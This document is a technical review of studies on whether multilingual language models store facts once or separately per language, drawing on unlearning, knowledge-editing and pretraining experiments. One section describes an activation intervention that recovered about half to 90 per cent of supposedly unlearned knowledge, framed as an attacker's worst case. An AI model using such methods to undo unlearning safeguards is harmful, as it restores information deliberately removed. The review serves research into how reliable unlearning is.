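Ifergan, Choshen and colleagues (2024), in *Beneath the Surface of Consistency*, describe two extremes. A model may keep a separate copy of each fact for every language, or it may keep one shared store and convert its contents into the language of the answer. Lizzo and Heck's removal tests suggested an arrangement in between, a shared core with a remainder for each language. The three make different predictions:

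| | Separate copies | One shared store | Shared core and remainders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taught in English and Turkish, unlearned in English | Turkish answer survives | Turkish answer survives if unlearning blocks only the English output, and disappears if it damages the store | Turkish answer weakens |
| Taught only in English, unlearned in English | Any Turkish answer disappears | Same as above | Any Turkish answer mostly disappears |
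| Changed to a new answer in English | Turkish answer stays as it was | Turkish answer changes too | Turkish answer changes for some facts |

Storing separate copies of a fact for each language doesn't rule out carry-over between languages. Goldman, Shaham and colleagues (2025) point out in *ECLeKTic* that a model can translate a fact when it answers, so a Turkish question may draw on an English copy.

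A leak alone doesn't show whether a model stores a fact separately for each language or in one shared copy. Suppose a model learned Carmen Montenegro's genre from both English and Turkish text, and after English unlearning it refuses the question in English but answers it in Turkish. Unlearning may have erased an English copy and left a Turkish one, or it may have cut the path from a single shared copy to English words. Either would produce the same replies. The size of the leak doesn't help either, because a half-deleted copy and a half-blocked path can produce the same score.

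One result from Xiang and colleagues counts against the idea that a model stores a fully independent copy of each fact in each language. They taught Qwen2.5-7B about the TOFU authors in five languages, then unlearned two authors in English, Chinese and Russian. The forget set contained no German or Turkish, yet scores on those two authors fell from 95 to 11 in German and from 92 to 17 in Turkish. Scores on the other authors fell by at most 2 points. Independent German and Turkish copies should have survived, but refusals learned in the three unlearning languages may carry over to German and Turkish, which would hide those copies without deleting them.

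### What unlearning changes, layer by layer

To find out where unlearning acts, Xiang and colleagues recorded Qwen's hidden state at the last token of each forget-set question and compared these states by cosine similarity. In the model taught in English, an English question and its translation had similar states through the early and middle layers. The similarity dropped sharply near the output, where the model prepares to answer in the translation's language. The drop was smaller when the model was asked to answer in English.

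English unlearning hardly affected this pattern before the late layers. The states for a given question also stayed close to their pre-unlearning values for about the first two-thirds of the layers, though they changed more in Chinese, and diverged only after that. This fits Xiang and colleagues' view that unlearning mostly blocks the step from a shared representation to words, and it favours the idea that languages share a store of facts but have language-specific output.

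However, the comparison is between questions, whose internal states could be similar even if the model lacks the answers. For example, "What genre does Carmen Montenegro write in?" means the same as its Turkish translation, whether or not the model has any information about her. Xiang and colleagues caution that similar states don't show that the model is retrieving the same fact. They also found high similarity between unrelated questions, so only the differences between layers and models are informative.

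A high similarity can also hide an important change. Two states of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.99 still differ by about a seventh of that length, and later layers may depend on that difference. Xiang and colleagues also found that unlearning does change the states in early layers. They averaged the states of all forget-set questions at each layer and measured how far unlearning moved the average. For most languages, the shift was about equally large at every depth. In Chinese, it was much larger between roughly layers 8 and 18. Only the part of the change that differs from question to question grows towards the output.

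Xiang and colleagues also compared the unlearned model with the original Qwen, which had not been trained on information about the authors. They reasoned that successful unlearning should return the states for forget-set questions to where they were in the original model. Instead, the states ended up about as far from the original as they had been before unlearning. Xiang and colleagues interpret this as a sign that unlearning had suppressed or reorganised the knowledge without fully removing it.

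The states should be compared with those of a reference model retrained on only the other 198 authors, but Xiang and colleagues did not train one. The original Qwen is the wrong target because training on those 198 authors would itself move the states away from the original, even for questions about authors the model had never read about.

### Knowledge that came back

A recovery experiment gives stronger evidence of suppression. Xiang and colleagues used English questions about authors the model was meant to remember to estimate the general change that unlearning makes to a model's internal activity. They then counteracted that change in the unlearned model while it answered questions about the authors it had been trained to forget. This restored about half of the lost knowledge in Qwen and about 90 per cent in Gemma 2 9B.

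The intervention contained no information about the forgotten authors, so any specific facts it restored must still have been in the weights. Random disturbances of the same strength restored much less. The result also did not depend on the model having learned to refuse. On Gemma, the same approach recovered 42 to 81 per cent after gradient ascent, depending on the language, and 51 to 69 per cent after NPO.

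These figures are upper bounds. To measure the worst case, Xiang and colleagues tuned the strength of the intervention on the forget set itself, choosing the settings that recovered the most. An attacker without the answers could not tune it this way and would probably recover less. Part of the gain may also come from guessing, since a model that stops refusing will sometimes guess right.

An intervention estimated from English questions also worked in the other four languages. When the researchers estimated it from Chinese questions instead, the best recovery in Qwen was 68 per cent in English, 56 in Turkish, 50 in Chinese, 42 in German and 38 in Russian. The suppression therefore seems to take a similar form in all five languages. This doesn't show whether the facts about an author are stored once or separately in each language, because the same suppression could act equally on one shared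 store or on five copies. The experiment undermines the assumption that unlearning in English deletes the English copy, since much of the knowledge could still be recovered in English.

### A shared workspace need not be a shared store

The idea that a model processes text in a common space and translates at the end predates the unlearning experiments. Xiang and colleagues trace it to *Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler and colleagues, 2024) and *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance* (Lim, Aji and Cohn, 2025). In their summary, this space lies close to the model's main pretraining language, often English.

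Wang, Adel and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Multilinguality*, found that models represent facts in a language-independent form through most layers and switch to language-specific forms only in the last few. Many wrong answers arose at this switch, even for facts the same model stated correctly in other languages. A linear shortcut past the final layers improved both accuracy and consistency across languages, so at least some of the right answers must have been present before the switch.

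Wang and colleagues see this as evidence that knowledge is shared across languages but output is fragile. It is good evidence of a shared workspace, meaning activity in which a concept has the same form whatever the language, but it doesn't show that the facts are stored in shared weights. A model could have learned Montenegro's genre twice, in different weights, with each copy producing the same concept of historical fiction in the middle layers. The activity would look language-independent, yet unlearning could remove one copy and leave the other.

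Even models that share no weights can represent sentences in similar ways. In *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026) compared small models, each trained on only one language, with separate vocabularies and non-parallel training text. They gave the models translations of the same sentences and measured CKA, the similarity score that MUTE uses to find shared layers. Across 36 language pairs, the final layers averaged 0.78 for matching sentences and 0.17 after the researchers shuffled the sentence pairs. English and German scored 0.82, and Chinese and Arabic scored 0.64.

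Zhou and colleagues then found a single rotation that approximately mapped the English model's hidden states onto the German model's. When they inserted a rotated English state into the German model as it completed a statement about a capital city, the German model usually switched to the English model's answer. Two models that share no weights can therefore use almost interchangeable representations of a fact. Deleting the fact from the English model would leave it in the German one.

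A high CKA therefore can't show that a model stores facts for two languages in the same place. The cosine similarities reported by Xiang and colleagues are stronger evidence of overlap, because rotating one language's representations relative to the other's would normally destroy them. If they are well above the similarities for unrelated questions, the two languages are using the same directions within the model, as they would with a shared workspace. This still doesn't show which weights supplied the fact.

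### Facts that a model knows in only some languages

If a model stored all its facts in one place and could access them freely from any language, it could usually answer a question in Hindi that it could answer in German, provided it could write Hindi. Goldman and colleagues tested this with real facts from pretraining, taken from Wikipedia articles that existed in only one of 12 languages, such as the German article on Tobias Meister, who dubs Brad Pitt. They made 384 questions from these articles, which human annotators checked, and translated each question into the other 11 languages.

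Their transfer score is the share of questions a model answers correctly, counting only facts it gets right in the source language. Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro scored 65 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-4o 67, while the open models scored far lower. In the two model families that Xiang and colleagues used for unlearning, Gemma 2 9B scored 40 per cent and Qwen2.5 7B 24. Facts about authors taught in English had also carried over better in Gemma than in Qwen. The transfer scores appear to include the source language itself, where a correct answer is automatic. Without it, Gemma would score about 35 per cent and Qwen about 17.

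The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and larger ones have since replaced them. Within the Qwen2.5 family, increasing size helped mostly up to 14 billion parameters, and a model five times that size scored only about 7 points higher. Larger models gained more from knowing additional facts than from sharing them better across languages.

Failure to transfer can come from a separate copy or from a shared fact that the question doesn't reach. Goldman and colleagues gave Gemini 2.0 Flash hints that help distinguish missing knowledge from inaccessible knowledge. The last column follows from dividing the overall success rate by the transfer score:

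| Hint | Right in both languages | Transfer score | Right in the source language |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.5% | 62.3% | 55% |
| Use knowledge from another language | 35.3% | 64.4% | 55% |
| Name of the source language | 41.4% | 70.0% | 59% |
| Article's title in the source language | 47.4% | 75.8% | 63% |
| The article itself | 94.3% | 96.0% | 98% |

Naming the source language raised transfer by nearly 8 points, so some of these facts must have been in the weights even though an ordinary question didn't retrieve them. The hint may also make guessing easier, since a fact known mainly in Korean probably concerns Korea, and it improved answers in the source language too. Both storage arrangements can explain the rest of the gain, because a hint could direct the model to a Korean copy or help it retrieve the fact from a shared store.

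How a model gets from a question to a stored fact seems to matter as much as how it turns that fact into an answer. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency*, asked models to translate the names in each fact as well as to state the fact. Models gave consistent answers mainly where they could match the names across languages. Adding the English name of the subject to a question in another language substantially improved recall. In these cases the model had the fact but failed to retrieve it from the name in the original question.

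Some gaps between languages may reflect uncertainty more than missing knowledge. *Rethinking Cross-lingual Gaps from a Statistical Viewpoint* (2025) distinguishes biased errors, which a barrier between languages would cause, from answers that merely vary more in the weaker language. For example, if a model answered a Hindi question correctly four times out of ten and gave six different wrong answers the other times, the fact would seem to be stored but recalled with low confidence. If it gave the same wrong answer all ten times, a barrier would be more likely. Most leak tests take only one answer per question, so they can't distinguish these cases.

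Training can reduce the gaps, which suggests that the separation isn't fixed. Ai, Ihsani and Kan (2025), in *Are Knowledge and Reference in Multilingual Language Models Cross-Lingually Consistent?*, found that consistency varied with script and language family and was limited by a bottleneck at a particular layer. Training on text that mixes languages, or with an objective that aligns words across languages, gave the most promising improvements. von Rad, Arts and colleagues (2026), in *PolyFact*, compared several kinds of further training on 60,000 facts in 12 languages. Reinforcement learning with rewards pooled across languages generalised best to languages outside the training set in the multilingual model they tested, and was also associated with less specialisation by language inside the model. Ordinary fine-tuning gave the highest accuracy on questions like those in training but not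 the greatest consistency.

If such training makes languages share more of their representations, it might also help forgetting spread from one language to others. It might equally create new leaks by making a fact available in languages where the model couldn't produce it before. None of these experiments included unlearning.

### Changing a fact instead of removing it

Knowledge editing tests storage more directly because it changes the weights. An edit changes a model's answer to one factual question, such as where Alan Turing was born. If the model uses the same stored fact in every language, it should give the new birthplace in all of them.

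Ifergan and colleagues tested this in several models of about 7 billion weights. They assembled some 35,000 facts in 13 languages and edited 500 correctly answered facts per language. BLOOM, the most multilingual of the models, showed the most sharing between languages with different scripts. When it answered correctly about a fact in one language, it also did so in a language with another script 36 per cent of the time on average. But an edit carried over to such a language only 8.4 per cent of the time. Edits carried over much more often between languages within the Latin or Cyrillic group than from one group to the other.

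They conclude that consistent answers don't imply shared storage, since the model may have learned the same fact separately in each language. However, the two percentages are not directly comparable. An edit counted as shared only if it produced the exact new answer in the other language. An edit that destroyed the old Hindi answer without producing the new one would count as a failure, although it would be a success for unlearning. Languages with the same script also often spell names identically, so an edit that makes "Madrid" more likely after an English question may do the same after a Spanish one, even if the model stores the fact separately in each language.

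*CLM-Bench* (2026) gives the clearest case of independence between languages. When the same fact was edited to one new answer in English and another in Chinese, the model gave a different answer in each language. The two edits changed hidden states in nearly perpendicular directions. This favours separate copies of the fact, or at least separate paths from the fact to its expression in each language.

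Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing*, worked out why English edits fail elsewhere. The editing methods they studied treat part of a layer as a memory. A question about a fact produces a list of numbers called a key, $k$, and the weight matrix $W$ turns that key into a value that encodes the answer. An English edit with ROME, the simplest of these methods, adds a change $\Delta W$ chosen so that

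$$\Delta W\,k_{\text{en}} = r_{\text{en}},$$

where $r_{\text{en}}$ is the change in value that produces the new English answer. A Hindi question has a different key, so the same edit delivers only a scaled version, $\alpha\, r_{\text{en}}$. An edit made directly in Hindi would have delivered another change, $r_{\text{hi}}$. Verma and colleagues split this into a part along the English change and a part at right angles to it, $r_{\text{hi}} = \gamma\, r_{\text{en}} + r_\perp$. The squared gap between what Hindi needs and what the English edit delivers, relative to the size of the English change, is then

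$$(\gamma-\alpha)^2 + \frac{\lVert r_\perp\rVert^2}{\lVert r_{\text{en}}\rVert^2}.$$

A stronger signal can reduce the first term but not the second. In Llama 3.1 8B, the German averages are $\gamma = 0.47$, $\alpha = 0.21$ and a relative length of 0.91 for $r_\perp$. The two terms are therefore about 0.07 and 0.83, so over 90 per cent of the squared gap lies in directions that the English edit can't produce. For Hindi, the share is about 95 per cent. Choosing the best layer separately for each of 82 facts reduced the length of $r_\perp$ only to between 0.77 and 0.80.

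These values also show some overlap. About a fifth of the squared length of the German change lies along the English one, as does about 6 per cent of the Hindi change, whereas unrelated directions in such a large space would barely overlap. This suggests that the changes share a small component but mostly differ. Much of that component may be common to all edits rather than specific to individual facts, because when Verma and colleagues tried to predict each fact's change in another language from its English change, the best predictor explained less than 4 per cent of the variation, even in German. The predictors might have done better with more training examples.

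Verma and colleagues next trained Llama to make its hidden states more alike across languages, then repeated the edits. Success means that the new answer became more probable than the old one. The table also includes AlphaEdit, a newer method designed to protect the model's other knowledge:

| Asked in | AlphaEdit success | ROME success | ROME after alignment | $\alpha$, before and after alignment |
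|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 90% | 73% | 61% | 0.21, 0.86 |
| Hindi | 59% | 50% | 50% | 0.03, 0.62 |
| Urdu | 54% | 47% | 59% | 0.02, 0.52 |
| Chinese | 58% | 34% | 40% | 0.09, 0.58 |

A model with no information about a fact would rank the new answer higher about half the time, so AlphaEdit's results in the three distant languages are weak evidence of transfer. AlphaEdit succeeded 97 per cent of the time in English. ROME succeeded only 51 per cent of the time in English, less often than in German, so it is a poor basis for comparing languages.

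Alignment let far more of the English edit reach every language, but success rose clearly only in Urdu and Chinese. Making languages more similar inside the model evidently doesn't give them a common store of facts. The formula doesn't explain the results well. With the average values, the gap shrank slightly in German, where success fell, and grew in Urdu, where success rose. In the unaligned model, the gap was only weakly correlated (0.10 to 0.22) with how much worse an English edit performed than one made in the language of the question.

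Right angles between the changes for different languages also don't prove that the model stores the fact separately for each language. The Hindi change has to make the model write a Hindi answer, so it includes whatever the model needs to choose Hindi words. The model could retrieve the same fact from an earlier layer for two languages and still need very different changes at layer 20 of 32, where these measurements come from. Verma and colleagues accept that their results don't rule out shared representations, and that the layer where an edit works need not be where the model stores the fact.

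### How separate copies form in pretraining

Training models from scratch avoids some of this uncertainty, because the experimenter controls where each fact comes from. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* describes bilingual models that read invented facts 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 times in each language. The researchers estimated how much each reading contributes to accuracy in language $A$:

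$$\text{accuracy}_A = c + \beta_A N_A + \beta_B N_B,$$

where $N_A$ and $N_B$ are the numbers of readings in the two languages. The ratio $\beta_B/\beta_A$ gives the value of a foreign reading compared with a native one. For English and Arabic in a model with 360 million weights, it was 0.9 per cent. By this estimate, reading a fact a thousand times in Arabic helped an English question about as much as reading it nine times in English. The figure was 1.9 per cent for English and Russian, and 5.9 per cent in a model with 7 billion weights.

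The researchers then removed every linguistic difference by training models on two versions of English that were identical except for the token numbers assigned to pieces of words. The models transferred practically no knowledge between the versions, even when trained on the same documents in both. They learned similarly structured representations for each version but did not link the matching words. This supports the view that models store facts separately for each language, and it fits the results of Zhou and colleagues, who also found matching structure without shared facts.

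Linking the copies changed the result abruptly. When matching tokens shared 20 per cent of their initial representation throughout training, a reading in the foreign language was 9 per cent as useful as one in the native language. When they shared 50 per cent, it was 83 per cent as useful. Shared tokens may therefore help explain why forgetting in Aya spread best among languages with the Latin alphabet. However, when matching tokens started with identical representations that could change during training, the figure was 79 per cent, so training partly undid the link.

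Mixing languages within documents and aligning hidden states raised the value of a foreign reading to only 2.2 and 2.5 per cent in the English–Arabic model, although similar remedies looked promising to Ai and colleagues. The studies measured different things, and training can make a model's answers more consistent without making it learn new facts equally well from either language.

Blum and colleagues found that the separation begins very early in training. It depends on how easily a model can identify a text's language and on how much the language helps it predict the facts. They studied small models in a controlled setting, and most commercial models are trained on far more text in far more languages. Gemini's transfer score of 65 per cent shows that much more sharing is possible, even if some of those facts also appeared in other languages outside Wikipedia.

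### Telling a blocked answer from a surviving copy

Facts taught in only one language make the test easier, because no second copy can come from other training text. Suppose a model learned a fact only in English but can also state it in German. If unlearning in English deletes the only copy, the German answer should disappear too. If the German answer survives, unlearning has more likely blocked the path to English words. In Gemma, most such answers disappeared. Deletion could explain this, but the recovery experiment suggests that unlearning may instead have blocked several languages at once. Low scores in every language are therefore not enough to show deletion. The experimenter must also try to restore the fact without supplying it again, and make the same attempt on a retrained reference model.

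An experimenter could teach a model a different version of the same fact in each language. The English text might say that Carmen Montenegro writes historical fiction and the Turkish text that she writes horror. After the fact is unlearned in English, an intervention derived only from other authors might restore an answer to English questions. The answer "historical fiction" would mean that the English version had survived but been blocked, while "horror" would suggest that English questions were now drawing on what the model had learned in Turkish. *CLM-Bench* has already shown that a model can hold different answers in two languages, although it tested editing rather than unlearning.

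Contradictory facts could themselves lead the model to store separate copies, because they make a text's language useful for predicting its content, which is one of the conditions Blum and colleagues linked to separation. The experimenter would therefore have to give most authors the same details in every language and mark only a few with contradictory ones. If facts about the marked authors leaked about as much as facts about the others before any attempt at recovery, the marking would probably not have changed how the model stored them.

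Another test would locate the damage directly by replacing the late layers of the unlearned model with those of the same model before unlearning. If the English answers returned, the earlier layers might still contain what the model needs to produce them, or the restored layers might have supplied the facts themselves. Putting the same late layers into a retrained reference would distinguish these explanations. If the facts appeared there too, the late layers would have supplied them. If they appeared only in the unlearned model, unlearning must have left them in the earlier layers and kept them from reaching the output.
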